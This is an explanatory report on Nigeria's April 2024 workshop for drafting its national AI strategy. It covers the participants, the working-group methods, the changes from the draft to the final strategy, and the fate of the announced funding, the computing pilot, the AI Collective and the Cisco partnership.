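# Nigeria's National AI Strategy Workshop, Abuja, April 2024

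## Why did Nigeria hold the workshop, and who organised and attended it?

From 15 to 18 April 2024, Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy held a workshop in Abuja to draft the country's first national artificial intelligence (AI) strategy. The ministry invited about 120 people, including academics, officials and technology company staff, and split them into eight working groups. At the close of the workshop, the minister, Bosun Tijani, announced partnerships and a plan for a Nigerian large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to understand and produce language. The ministry released a draft strategy in August 2024 and a final version in September 2025.

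The workshop's official theme was developing a "High-level Strategy and Implementation Plan". In its 3 April announcement, *Ministry's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop to Attract 120 Experts* (FMCIDE, 2024), the ministry said it expected a draft covering policies, investments and governance structures, with a roadmap for carrying them out. Most of the record comes from the ministry and its agencies, and much of the press coverage repeats their statements.

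### The ministry and its agencies

The ministry sets policy for telecommunications and the digital economy. It oversees the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), headed by Kashifu Inuwa. NITDA's core mandate is to help information technology grow in Nigeria, according to PRNigeria's *NITDA Establishes National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotic NCAIR*. NITDA created the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), a research and innovation centre in Abuja. NCAIR calls itself a "special purpose vehicle" of NITDA, operating under the ministry.

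The same people work across these bodies. NCAIR's final *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) credits Tijani with its "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, NCAIR's national director, with its "modelling". Ajala is also the minister's technical adviser and was the lead technical editor of NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026), the official account of the strategy's first two years.

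### The route to April 2024

NCAIR says it opened on 13 November 2020. Inuwa said at the time that the centre would prepare Nigeria for the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a common label for the economic changes that AI, robotics and connected devices may bring. NITDA also made the first attempt at a national AI policy. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a database of AI policies, records that NITDA began calling for public contributions in August 2022.

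Tijani took office in August 2023 and reopened the process within days. On 28 August he posted a white paper on X. Its economic argument, set out in FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), relied on two outside forecasts. The consultancy PwC estimated that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, projected up to $234 billion for Africa. The ministry also gave bias, privacy and the automation of jobs as reasons for having a strategy. It said it would build on NITDA's work but add leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent as authors, wherever they lived.

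To find them, the ministry's team used Lens, a database of scholarly publications. It extracted 1,349 AI publications by authors at Nigerian institutions, along with the top 50,000 AI journal articles worldwide for each year from 2018 to 2023, and split every article into one record per author. The Nigerian set held 5,127 author records and the worldwide set held 1,195,598. The ministry gave the merged total as 1,201,366, which is 641 more than the sum of the two sets, even though the team said it had dropped records with no author.

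A more serious weakness than the arithmetic was that publication data show where an author works but do not directly identify descent. A worldwide search of journal articles also misses much of the best AI research, which appears in conference proceedings. Tijani also asked Nigerians to send him details of any top researcher they knew, according to Nairametrics' *FG seeks Nigeria's top researchers to create National AI Strategy* (2023).

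In October 2023 the ministry published a strategic plan for 2023 to 2027. Its best-known target, reported in FMCIDE's *Dr. 'Bosun Tijani Unveils Strategic Blueprint for Ministry*, was to train three million Nigerians in technical skills through the Three Million Technical Talent programme (3MTT). The plan also aimed to raise Nigeria from 96th to the top 50 in AI readiness by 2030 and to make the country one of the world's ten leading locations for training AI models. Another goal, reported in The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigeria targets 50,000 AI jobs by 2030*, was to create 50,000 AI jobs by that year. Techpoint Africa's *Bosun Tijani unveils plan to equip 3 million Nigerians with tech skills* pointed out that the plan stated objectives but was not an operational plan. The ministry still needed a document that set out how to reach the goals.

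The ministry had also started to fund research. Under the Nigeria Artificial Intelligence Research Scheme, it selected 45 startups and researchers for grants of ₦5 million each. Condia's *Nigeria awards AI research grant to Lendsqr and 44 other startups* names the financial technology company Lendsqr among them. Voice of Nigeria's *NAIR scheme* put the total at ₦225 million and reported that 26 experts helped with the selection. In Nairametrics' *Tech schemes we have awarded N200 million grants to 55 researchers innovators* (2024), Tijani later spoke of ₦200 million for 55 recipients across this scheme and a second one, but 45 grants of ₦5 million would alone exceed that sum. When he announced the workshop, Tijani cited both schemes as evidence that the ministry already worked with Nigerian academics and entrepreneurs on AI.

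Those efforts did not amount to a coordinated policy. FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (August 2024 draft) lists several barriers to AI in Nigeria, including "inconsistent and fragmented policies", a fragmented ecosystem and the country's track record in carrying out projects.

### Sponsors and method

The ministry's announcement named Luminate, a philanthropic foundation, first among the supporters. The other outside backers were Google, Meta, Microsoft, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture (UNESCO), and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The Nigerian participants included NITDA, NCAIR, the Nigerian Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, the Universal Service Provision Fund, which pays for telecoms in underserved areas, and Galaxy Backbone, a government-owned company that runs networks and a data centre.

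At the opening, Tijani thanked the six outside organisations as co-sponsors, according to FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Declares Artificial Intelligence Workshop Open*. Neither that statement nor the announcement gives the amount any of them contributed or separates money from help in kind. The $3.5 million in Inside Business' *Nigeria's AI Strategy Receives $3.5m Seed Funding* is a total for the strategy, so it doesn't show what the four-day workshop cost.

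The ministry said the workshop would use "human-centred design" to produce a strategy built around the needs of Nigerian citizens and communities. In this method, designers begin with the needs of the people who will live with a product or policy, usually by talking to them or watching them, and then revise their proposals based on those people's feedback. The ministry's August draft describes something closer to an expert meeting, with plenary sessions and break-out groups in which specialists compared practice abroad and analysed conditions in Nigeria. The ministry did thank people who had given interviews or supplied data, so other views may have reached the drafters that way. Its accounts of the four days do not describe sessions with ordinary users of public services or with workers whose jobs AI might change.

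### What the opening speakers asked for

Opening the workshop on Monday 15 April, Tijani said that the United States, Europe and Asia each had their own approach to developing and regulating AI, and that countries were still working separately. He expected these approaches to converge within four to five years. He therefore argued that Nigeria was "not far behind" and had a few years to influence common rules before they settled. Akintaro (2024) reported the same reasoning that day in *Nigeria moves to join global superpowers in AI development, regulation*, writing that Nigeria had to take an active part because global convergence was near.

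Tijani's forecast was for between 2028 and 2029. In the ministry's account, he offered no evidence for that date. It was more a reason to act quickly than a basis for his conclusion, since a country with a worked-out position has more to bring to international negotiations whether the rules converge in five years or in fifteen.

He also asked participants to look beyond Nigeria and Africa and to "build a new way of AI that is for the entire world". Faruk Yabo, the ministry's permanent secretary (its most senior civil servant), wanted a strategy that the government could implement, and he asked the experts to take account of Nigeria's cultural values, traditional norms, national security and sovereignty. The two requests are compatible, but a document written to shape global rules needs different contents from one written for Nigerian civil servants to carry out.

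Inuwa told participants that AI could help Nigeria diversify its economy, strengthen national security and raise productivity. He too cited the figure of $15.7 trillion by 2030. FMCIDE reports that he attributed it to the World Economic Forum, but the ministry's own white paper credits PwC.

### Who took part

Attendance is usually given as 120, but none of the sources cited here is an independent head count. The announcement of 3 April said the workshop would bring together 120 people. Inside Business later reported that it had "gathered about 120", in a sentence that otherwise follows the announcement almost word for word. Two years later, NCAIR repeated the number but described all of them as Nigerian experts from the country and its diaspora, while Tijani's foreword to the same publication refers to Nigerian and international experts.

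NCAIR names 151 contributors in a longer list at the back of the final strategy, but that list covers the whole consultation. Public feedback, expert reviews and online sessions continued until January 2025, according to OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry that Nigeria's national contact point supplied. The list therefore does not establish who was in Abuja in April 2024. It gives only 150 affiliations for the 151 names, and the affiliations break down as follows.

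| Type of organisation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Universities in Nigeria | 25 |
| Universities abroad | 25 |
| Large foreign technology companies: Huawei (7), Meta (5), Microsoft (5), Amazon (3), Google (2), LinkedIn (1) | 23 |
| Nigerian federal bodies and one state-owned power company | 13 |
| Data Science Nigeria | 9 |
| UN agencies: UNESCO (4), UNDP (2) | 6 |
| Awarri | 4 |
| News media | 4 |
| Luminate | 2 |
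| Others, including banks, startups, investors, data-centre firms, professional bodies and non-profits | 39 |

Academics make up a third of the entries, which fits the ministry's original plan to build the strategy around researchers. The entries also reflect the search for Nigerians abroad. Of the 25 from foreign universities, nine are from Britain, four from South Africa and three from the United States. They include Sanmi Koyejo, who has co-written work on fairness in machine learning, and David Adelani, who works on language technology for African languages.

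Data Science Nigeria, an AI training and research organisation, has nine entries in the list of contributors, more than any other body. One is a duplicate, because its founder, Olubayo Adekanmbi, appears both with and without the title "Dr." Its other staff appear together at the end of the list. That would fit a team that helped with the drafting, and the ministry did thank Data Science Nigeria by name in the August 2024 draft. In the same passage it thanked Lagos Business School and Galaxy Backbone, which have no entries, so the list omits some of the institutions that the ministry credited with helping to produce the strategy.

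Civil society groups are harder to count, because the line between a non-profit, a think tank and a social enterprise is unclear. Under a generous definition, the contributor list has about seven, including the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development, the Nigeria Computer Society and the Nigerian Economic Summit Group, a policy forum. The ministry knew of others that are not on the list. Its August draft has a map of Nigeria's AI ecosystem that includes the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, the civic technology organisation Citizens Gavel and the women's technology network ArewaLadies4Tech. The list also has no trade unions, farmers' associations or organisations of disabled people.

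Parts of government are also missing. The health and education ministries each have an entry, but the agriculture, labour and justice ministries have none, although Tijani had named agriculture among the fields in which AI could help most. None of Nigeria's 36 state governments appears. Of the 25 Nigerian university entries, 11 belong to institutions in the south-west, the region around Lagos, one belongs to an institution in the south-east, and none belongs to one in the Niger Delta states of the south-south. These absences weaken Tijani's claim in the 2026 look-back that the process was "intentionally inclusive". They do not prove that nobody raised the concerns of farmers or of the Delta, because an affiliation is a poor guide to where people come from or whose interests they have in mind. Adekanmbi wrote the look-back's preface and led its content, so the evidence for inclusiveness comes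 largely from people who ran the process or helped to write the strategy.

Companies with a commercial interest in the outcome were well represented. The six outside co-sponsors account for 20 of the 150 listed affiliations. Huawei, which the ministry did not name as a sponsor, has more entries than any other technology company. The list also includes Awarri, the Lagos startup that the ministry chose to build the language model, and 21st Century Technologies, a Nigerian company named as one of the ministry's new partners in the headline of FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024).

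Governments that write technology policy usually consult the firms that build the technology, and Nigeria had few other sources of experience with large AI systems. The list omits what each contributor proposed and whether anyone declared an interest, so readers can't tell from it whether a sponsor or contractor changed the text. They also can't tell whether Awarri's four contributors joined the consultation before or after the ministry picked the company, because NCAIR published the names in September 2025, more than a year after that choice.

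## How did four days of group work become a national strategy?

The eight working groups covered talent and workforce development, research and innovation, adoption and sector focus, policy and governance, infrastructure and ecosystem, international collaboration, ethics and social impact, and safety and regulation. In an appendix to its August 2024 draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024*, the ministry described how the groups worked. It formed them from themes it had "previously identified", so participants worked within a structure the organisers had chosen.

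### The four stages

Each group first brainstormed what Nigeria should aim for in AI by 2030. Participants then reviewed the proposals together and merged them into one national vision statement. In the August draft, the vision is for Nigeria "to be a global leader in harnessing the transformative power of AI".

Each group then set "SMART" goals for its theme, which usually means specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Each such goal has a number and a deadline, so people can later check whether the country has met it.

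In the third stage, the groups proposed initiatives to reach their goals. For each initiative, they had to work out what it depended on, who needed to take part, what resources and time it would need, and its likely benefits and risks. They finished with a high-level roadmap that included timelines, progress indicators and a "process owner" responsible for each initiative.

At every stage, each group presented its work to the others, who commented on whether the proposals were practical and looked for ways to work together. The ministry wanted to avoid duplicated effort, which was a risk because the policy, ethics and safety groups all dealt with rules for AI. The appendix gives no example of a proposal that changed after a presentation.

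The workshop's official theme included an implementation plan, and the roadmaps should have supplied much of it. But the implementation chapter of the August draft consists of four empty headings: governance and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and funding. According to the appendix, the groups did produce roadmaps, so the ministry either left them out or was still working on them. The draft also omits most of the measurable goals. For example, one expected outcome is more highly skilled AI professionals within five years, but the draft gives no target number.

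### From eight groups to five pillars

The drafters merged the groups' work into five pillars: infrastructure, the AI ecosystem (partnerships, talent and startups), adoption across the economy, responsible and ethical AI, and governance. The draft's text assigns the groups' goals to these pillars as follows.

| Working group | Pillars |
|---|---|
| Talent and workforce development | Ecosystem; adoption |
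| Research and innovation | Infrastructure; responsible AI |
| Adoption and sector focus | Adoption |
| Policy and governance | Responsible AI; governance |
| Infrastructure and ecosystem | Infrastructure; ecosystem |
| International collaboration and engagement | Ecosystem |
| Ethics and social impact | Responsible AI |
| Safety and regulation | None |

The account places research capacity and AI centres under Pillars 1 and 4, which looks like a mistake, because Pillar 4 is about ethics and the plan for AI centres is in Pillar 2. The drafters probably changed the pillars without updating every passage. A figure near the end of the draft lists a different set of five pillars: a world-class ecosystem, adoption, responsible AI, a sustainable ecosystem, and governance. Research fits the first and fourth of those well. Other traces of the older numbering remain, including an introduction to Pillar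 4 that calls it Pillar 3.

The pillars in the figure do not include infrastructure. The drafters seem to have combined the two ecosystem pillars into one, "Building and Sustaining a World-class AI Ecosystem", and used the freed slot for infrastructure. Infrastructure, which had shared a working group with the wider ecosystem, became the first pillar of the strategy.

The infrastructure pillar has one objective and four strategies. Nigeria would set up national centres for high-performance computing, which links many processors to handle large calculations. Researchers, startups and businesses would have access to these centres. The government would support the development of AI chips and software, preferably made in Nigeria. Clusters of AI computers would run on clean energy and take less than half of their power from the national grid. Companies that invested in AI infrastructure would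 get tax breaks.

The limit on grid power is unusually precise for the draft, and it addresses the costly and unreliable electricity that the ministry listed among Nigeria's weaknesses. The rest of the pillar is much vaguer. The workshop had asked the groups for resources, timelines and process owners, but the pillar gives no number, location or cost for the computing centres and names no responsible agency. A reader can't tell whether the ministry meant a room of servers or a national supercomputer. OECD's summary of the final strategy still includes the computing centres and clean-energy clusters.

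### What happened to the safety group

Safety and regulation is the only group missing from the text on how the groups match the pillars. The accompanying figure includes it, and the appendix mentions it once, as the group that would define strategies for reducing risk.

The working group's theme reached the draft strategy. The ministry proposed a regulator and a national risk management framework under the governance pillar, with protocols for safety and security risks. The draft also has a long chapter on risk, but it is unclear how much of that chapter came from the working group, because most of it summarises publications by consultancies and other outside bodies.

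The chapter relies heavily on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework has four functions: "govern" covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" identifies the context and risks of an AI system, "measure" assesses those risks, and "manage" decides what to do about them. The ministry titled the passage "Applying NIST Framework in Nigeria" but did not name a Nigerian body to carry out any of these functions. The ministry's summary also lists only six of NIST's seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, omitting "safe".

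The draft lists 25 risks from AI. They include "existential risks", which usually means threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and "goal alignment risk", the possibility that an AI system will pursue aims its developers did not intend. The list also includes job losses, an AI arms race and the inability to measure return on investment. The ministry scored the risks for probability and impact, but it did not explain the scores or propose a specific response to existential or goal alignment risk.

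The strategy includes planned responses to six other risks, but those are risks to its own success, such as a funding shortfall or slow adoption by companies. The ministry gave its highest rating, "extreme", to public distrust of AI over bias and privacy violations. It proposed ethics principles, clear regulation and a public campaign to promote trust, though the campaign might help the strategy succeed without making any AI system safer.

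The final version appears to take a similar approach. It refers to the NIST framework and to the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety that Nigeria signed, according to *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026). The OECD's summary describes a planned framework for economic, ethical, societal and technical risks, which closely match the four categories in the August draft, but does not mention existential risk or goal alignment.

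### From the draft to the final version

In its 2026 look-back, NCAIR calls the workshop's product an "initial draft", which then went through consultation, refinement and technical review. The August version cites web pages accessed on 12 and 13 June 2024, so work on the background material was probably still under way two months after the workshop. The public could comment once the ministry released the draft, and the consultation continued until January 2025.

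By April 2025 the strategy had 12 goals and 34 initiatives, according to Yinka David-West, dean of Lagos Business School (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*). Buza and Taha also give 34 initiatives for the final version. The August draft has 12 goals and 32 numbered strategies. Judging by these numbers, the consultation made little difference to the size of the plan, although the drafters may have rewritten individual initiatives.

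The ministry published the final version on 19 September 2025 as a "living document", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The main elements changed little.

| | Draft, August 2024 | Final version, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024–2028 | 2025–2029 |
| Pillars | Five | The same five |
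| Initiatives | 32 | 34 |
| Skills target | AI skills for at least 70% of the workforce aged 16–35, including 50% women | The same |
| Jobs target | Cut unemployment by five percentage points | The same |
| Regulator | Independent AI Governance Regulatory Body | The same |
| Ethics body | AI Ethics Expert Group | The same |

The research behind the strategy also stayed largely the same. Entries 30 to 72 of the reference list in NCAIR's final version match the draft's citations almost one for one, and every access date given in those entries is 13 June 2024. AI changed a good deal in the fifteen months between that date and publication, but the sources do not seem to have been revisited.

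Both numerical targets needed more work. The draft gives no baseline for unemployment. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics put the rate at 5.3% in the first quarter of 2024, counting anyone who works at least an hour a week as employed. A cut of five percentage points would almost eliminate unemployment by that measure. The ministry may have had a different measure in mind, such as youth unemployment or underemployment, but the draft doesn't name one.

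The skills target is also very large. According to the draft, Nigeria has over 200 million people, with 42% under 15 and about 70% under 30, which implies at least 56 million aged 15 to 29. Even if only half of them were in the workforce, the target would mean teaching AI skills to about 20 million people. NCAIR counts more than 700,000 people reached by AI skills programmes in the strategy's first two years, but a programme can reach people without teaching them a skill.

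The proposed regulator remained loosely defined. The August draft proposed an independent body to oversee national AI principles, check compliance with ethical standards and mediate disputes. The same passage described it as a "cross-functional" group that would review individual uses of AI. The ministry did not say who would appoint its members, what penalties it could impose or how it would relate to the data protection authority. The regulator's role also overlapped with that of the ethics group, which the ministry expected to give independent advice and oversee how organisations develop and use AI.

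### Purpose, money and privacy

Neither version settles what role Nigeria should play in AI. The August draft presents three options from the Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. A country can use AI mainly to improve its own economy and public services, specialise in something it can offer the world, or try to lead across the whole field. The ministry's vision of global leadership suggests the most ambitious option, but it also cites one index that ranks Nigeria 61st of 62 countries and another that ranks it last of 25, which suggests a more modest one. Trying to lead the field requires far more spending on research and computing than mainly adapting existing systems. According to the OECD, the final version keeps the goal of global leadership.

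Critics have focused on money. In July 2025, Okeke wrote on the technology site Techsoma that the lack of detailed timelines and funding mechanisms raised concerns. This was a fair reading of the draft, because its implementation chapter was empty. The ministry itself had rated a funding shortfall as a high risk and suggested public-private partnerships, among other remedies.

The final version has not settled the matter. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* found Nigeria strong on implementation but short of committed financing, according to Balogun in the newspaper BusinessDay. The OECD's entry lists a mechanism for monitoring the strategy and an evaluation planned by the government, but describes neither. Buza and Taha note that Kenya's government, by comparison, adopted an implementation roadmap alongside its AI strategy.

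The August draft was also weak on privacy. The ministry wrote that Nigeria should study citizens' attitudes to privacy before making policy, but none of the draft's 32 initiatives includes such a study. The ministry also wanted to make more public-sector data available for AI. It relied on the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023 to prevent abuse, though it acknowledged that the Act does not specifically address AI.

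Lagos Business School later surveyed 500 people about their views of AI, according to NCAIR. The survey breaks results down by gender, age, location, literacy and employment, which leaves few respondents in each group. It also covers attitudes to AI in general, so it only partly fills the gap the ministry had identified.

Stronger privacy protection came from a binding directive under the Data Protection Act rather than from the strategy, which isn't binding. The directive took effect in September 2025, the same month the ministry published the final version of the strategy. Buza and Taha explain that the directive requires organisations to assess the effects of high-risk data processing, including automated decisions about people. Organisations that use AI must also test their tools in low-risk settings, monitor them after deployment and stop using them if they can't reduce the risks enough.

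### Implementation in 2026

The strategy's official status was still unclear in 2026. In March, six months after the ministry published the final version, Tech Economy's *Nigeria AI strategy* (2026) described it as ready for rollout, with final approval expected from the National Assembly. Buza and Taha, whose information runs to July 2026, treat the strategy as adopted but non-binding.

Nigeria had no dedicated AI law, and the proposed regulator did not yet exist. Legislators were considering several competing bills. A Senate bill from February 2025 would create a National AI Commission, while a House bill from October 2024, combining four earlier proposals, would create a National AI Regulatory Authority. Another House bill, introduced in October 2025, would set rules for developing and using AI.

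The National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would instead make NITDA the AI regulator. In January 2026, WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* reported that legislators would probably pass the bill by March, but it was still under consideration in July. NITDA would classify AI systems by risk and require yearly impact assessments for high-stakes uses in finance, public administration and surveillance. This conflicts with the strategy's call for an independent regulator, because NITDA answers to the ministry and is mandated to promote the technology it would regulate. However, NITDA already has staff and some experience of oversight. Since February 2025, federal bodies have needed its approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth ₦10 million or more.

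Nigeria has no binding AI legislation, but existing regulators have begun to write rules for their own sectors. The Central Bank of Nigeria, for instance, requires independent yearly checks of the AI models that financial institutions use to detect money laundering. These rules make the gap narrower than Ochube (2026) suggested in *Ambition without architecture*, which argued that the absence of binding legislation would cause escalating harm. No single body, however, covers uses of AI that fall between these sectors. Even without such a regulator, Nigeria placed 38th in the world and first in Africa on the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, as Odoh (2026) reported in *Nigeria Ranks Africa’s First On Global AI Ranking Index*.

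The ethics group was also still a plan in July 2026. NCAIR's look-back lists related work, including a draft code of practice from NITDA and an ethics framework that an independent team developed, but it does not list the expert group or a national regulator. The Nigeria AI Collective, a network that Luminate funds, has done much of the coordination. It can organise training and meetings but has no legal power over companies or ministries.

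That limits what it can do about public data, which was to become easier to use under the August draft. Eleanya (2026) reported in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria's AI ambitions* that eight major government agencies held some of the country's most valuable data on its citizens but shared little of it.

The government has gone furthest with an institution that was not in the August draft, the National AI Trust. The Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, approved it in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*. Its members would be ten AI experts and the two ministers responsible for communications and science. According to the OECD, its mandate is to raise resources, provide oversight and guide AI development. With ministers among its members, the Trust would be poorly placed to act as the independent regulator the strategy proposed.

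Official accounts differ on whether the Trust exists. NCAIR described it as established in April 2026. Two months later, and sixteen months after the cabinet's approval, Tijani presented his "vision" for it at a two-day meeting hosted by Warwick Business School in London. *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) covered the event as a launch. Digital Policy Alert lists the Trust as still under deliberation.

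## What money, computing power and partnerships were announced, and what came of them?

At a dinner closing the workshop on 18 April 2024, Tijani announced four projects: a relaunch of NCAIR, a Nigerian language model, a computing pilot and the AI Collective. FMCIDE published the list the next day. The language model came out in September 2025. Of the other three projects, only the AI Collective has a clear public record of activity. There appears to be no public evidence that the computing pilot ran, or that the centre Cisco planned to build with NCAIR opened.

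Tijani told the dinner guests that CcHUB, the innovation hub he ran before entering government, had started in 2010 with half a million dollars from an outside funder, according to Inside Business. He also said that funding and manpower were "not a problem for Nigeria", because the president was willing to invest in infrastructure. His ministry's August draft, however, rated the funding risk as high.

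### The $3.5 million

The $3.5 million in "seed funding" that the press reported after the dinner consisted of $1.5 million in direct funding and $2 million that 21st Century Technologies was putting into the computing pilot. According to TVC News, Tijani said the full amount "has been received" from partners including UNDP, UNESCO, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Luminate, Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria and NITDA.

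This list is not a reliable record of donors. It omits 21st Century Technologies, which was to supply more than half of the total, and includes Lagos Business School and Data Science Nigeria, which were later expected to receive money. It looks more like a list of the workshop's partners. Nobody has published what Google, Meta or the UN agencies gave towards this sum, if anything.

The $1.5 million probably came from Luminate. In October, Nairametrics (2024) reported that the foundation planned to spend that amount over three years on the organisations managing the AI Collective. Tijani had said in April that the Collective would receive partners' funding for three years, so the sum, term and purpose match. No source explicitly says that it is the same money. Tijani called Luminate's funding "additional" in October, but he was comparing it with a Google-backed fund from the previous month.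 Nairametrics also reported that Luminate announced the funding after the workshop, which suggests that the money was a pledge in April.

One part of the total was a company's purchase of equipment, and the other was very likely a grant to organisations outside government. Neither gave the ministry money to carry out its plans, so the total was never a budget for the strategy. The ministry also had no costed plan in April 2024. If split evenly, Luminate's grant would give each of the three organisations about $167,000 a year.

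In a later initiative, NCAIR and Google opened a ₦100 million AI Fund (about $60,000 at the time) in September 2024 to give ten startups up to ₦10 million each. Google also offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, according to NCAIR's look-back. This offer is unrelated to the $3.5 million discussed above. Aiyegbusi and Ajala (2024) mentioned the workshop as background in *Calling the Next Generation of AI Innovators* and called the fund "an additional step".

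Members of Nigeria's technology community complained that the fund was too small to matter. Tijani replied that they had looked only at the size of the fund and missed the other support. The Google credits did have a far higher face value than the cash, but startups can spend them only with Google, so they did nothing to build computing capacity in Nigeria.

### The AI Collective

The ministry described the AI Collective as a "community of practice", which usually means a group of people in one field who meet to share knowledge. In April 2024, Tijani said that NITDA would lead it and Lagos Business School would run it. By October, its managers were Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development. ITWeb Africa reported that the business school would lead research and training and Data Science Nigeria would handle entrepreneurship and innovation.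 NCAIR now names the Policy Innovation Centre as coordinator, with the other three helping to carry out the work.

The Collective has had several launches. Tijani announced it at the dinner and launched it again in October 2024 with Luminate's backing, as Ranjan (2024) reported in *Dr. Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria AI Collective with $1.5 Million Backing*. Over 70 AI leaders then met in Lagos for what TechCabal's *Unveiling Nigeria’s AI Collective Ecosystem* called its "official launch". NCAIR dates that meeting to April 2025.

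Since then the Collective has been busy. NCAIR's list of its activities includes:

- a webinar on AI in healthcare with 220 participants
- a workshop for civil society organisations
- training for over 120 journalists, communication lecturers and media professionals
- an open online repository of Nigerian AI projects and data
- a video course for business leaders with over 20,000 views
- a monthly digest, which had reached six editions by April 2026
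- a pavilion at the AI summit in India

The list is what one would expect from a community of practice, and it makes the Collective the best-documented of the three projects. But it covers only activity and doesn't show whether a clinic adopted a tool after the webinar or whether the trained lecturers changed their courses. Adekanmbi, who led the look-back's content, also coordinates the Collective's work with startups, so he was reporting partly on his own work. There appears to be no public account of how the Collective has spent the $1.5 million.

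The three years of funding end in 2027. The Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative, another funder, have also supported the Collective. This may help it continue, but NCAIR does not give the size or length of their support.

### Cisco and the NCAIR relaunch

The ministry said NCAIR would relaunch with "new and improved capacity" and support from Cisco, the American networking company. The ministry set no targets for staff, equipment or research, so it is hard to check whether the relaunch happened as described.

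In May 2024, NITDA and Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding, according to Agrifocus Africa's *NITDA, CISCO Sign MoU On AI, Smart Agriculture, Others* (2024). Such a memorandum is a statement of intent and usually creates no binding duty to spend money. They planned to turn NCAIR into an "experience and incubation centre" for AI and cybersecurity. According to Techeconomy, the centre would help organisations design secure systems, with laboratories, equipment and rooms for design workshops. The memorandum also covered a broadband innovation centre, a demonstration farm, learning hubs and defence technology, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria’s NITDA partners Cisco to boost to AI, agritech*.

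A month after Tijani announced the relaunch, the upgrade was still a plan. There appears to be no public report that the centre opened, and NCAIR's look-back does not mention Cisco. NCAIR has remained active. It ran the AI Fund with Google, published the final strategy and hosted the website of a livestock technology contest that drew 497 applications, but these activities do not show what Cisco contributed.

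### The computing pilot

The pilot was meant to provide graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and perform most of the computation in training AI models. *AI workshop* (Akintaro, 2024) reported that 21st Century Technologies would pay for an initial set to "kickstart our national computing capacity", in Tijani's words. Galaxy Backbone would house them in its Abuja data centre. Researchers, startups and government bodies would get access through NCAIR for AI projects of national interest.

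The ministry did not say how to apply for that access, whether users would pay or who would decide which projects were of national interest. It also did not say how many GPUs there would be, when access would start, who would own the chips or what 21st Century Technologies would get in return for more than $2 million.

Tijani said that Galaxy Backbone was already allocating over one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of storage to AI projects. NCAIR counts over 6,000 hours of recorded speech among the datasets Nigeria has produced. These recordings would fill less than 1% of that space, even as uncompressed CD-quality audio. Storage was therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck, at least for language projects, and it can't substitute for processors. There appears to be no public record of which projects used the petabyte.

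The evidence that the pilot stalled is indirect but fairly strong. Users were supposed to reach the pilot through NCAIR, yet NCAIR's retrospective mentions neither 21st Century Technologies nor Galaxy Backbone. NCAIR warns that the retrospective is incomplete, but it includes even a feature film about AI, so a working national computing service would be an odd omission.

The language model is a better test because it was just the kind of project the pilot was for. Tijani announced it at the same dinner, a government agency was a partner, and it needed GPUs. But in September 2025 Awarri, which built the model, was relying on foreign cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, according to TechCabal's *The FG released an AI model for Nigerian languages*. Sunday Afariogun, Awarri's lead engineer on the project, said Nigeria would fall further behind if it waited for infrastructure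 before building software.

Awarri may have preferred the foreign services, which TechCabal called more reliable. That would be consistent with a pilot that existed but worked badly. Other developers were also short of computing power. Bilesanmi Faruk, co-founder of the education startup Lena, told TechCabal that small teams often could not afford the GPUs needed to train or adapt a model, and that the cost of cloud services made the problem worse.

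### Shared computing in 2026

On 26 June 2026, 26 months after the workshop, Tijani launched a service much like the pilot. It offers shared computing for AI through the Nigeria AI Scaling Hub, a programme that helps tested AI tools reach wider use. Onyemachi (2026), in *NAISH*, reported that Galaxy Backbone would host the computing resources with support from the Gates Foundation.

| | Computing pilot, April 2024 | AI Scaling Hub, June 2026 |
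|---|---|---|
| Host | Galaxy Backbone | Galaxy Backbone |
| Funder | 21st Century Technologies | Gates Foundation |
| Money | Over $2 million for GPUs | Part of $7.5 million over three years |
| Access | Through NCAIR | Through the hub |
| Users | Researchers, startups and government bodies | Researchers, startups and government bodies |

The hub looks like a separate project that fills the same gap as the pilot. Onyemachi mentions neither the pilot nor 21st Century Technologies. The government and the Gates Foundation had announced the hub a year earlier, as covered in TechAfrica News' *Gates Foundation Partners with Nigeria on $7.5M AI Initiative for Socioeconomic Development* (2025), and Lagos Business School is implementing it.

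The hub's computing capacity is unclear. Onyemachi does not give the number of GPUs, and Oluokun (2026) reported in *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* that the $7.5 million must also pay for technical help, policy support and partnerships. At the launch, Tijani invited startups to apply to a challenge that pairs them with public institutions. There appears to be no public figure yet for how many people have used the computing service.

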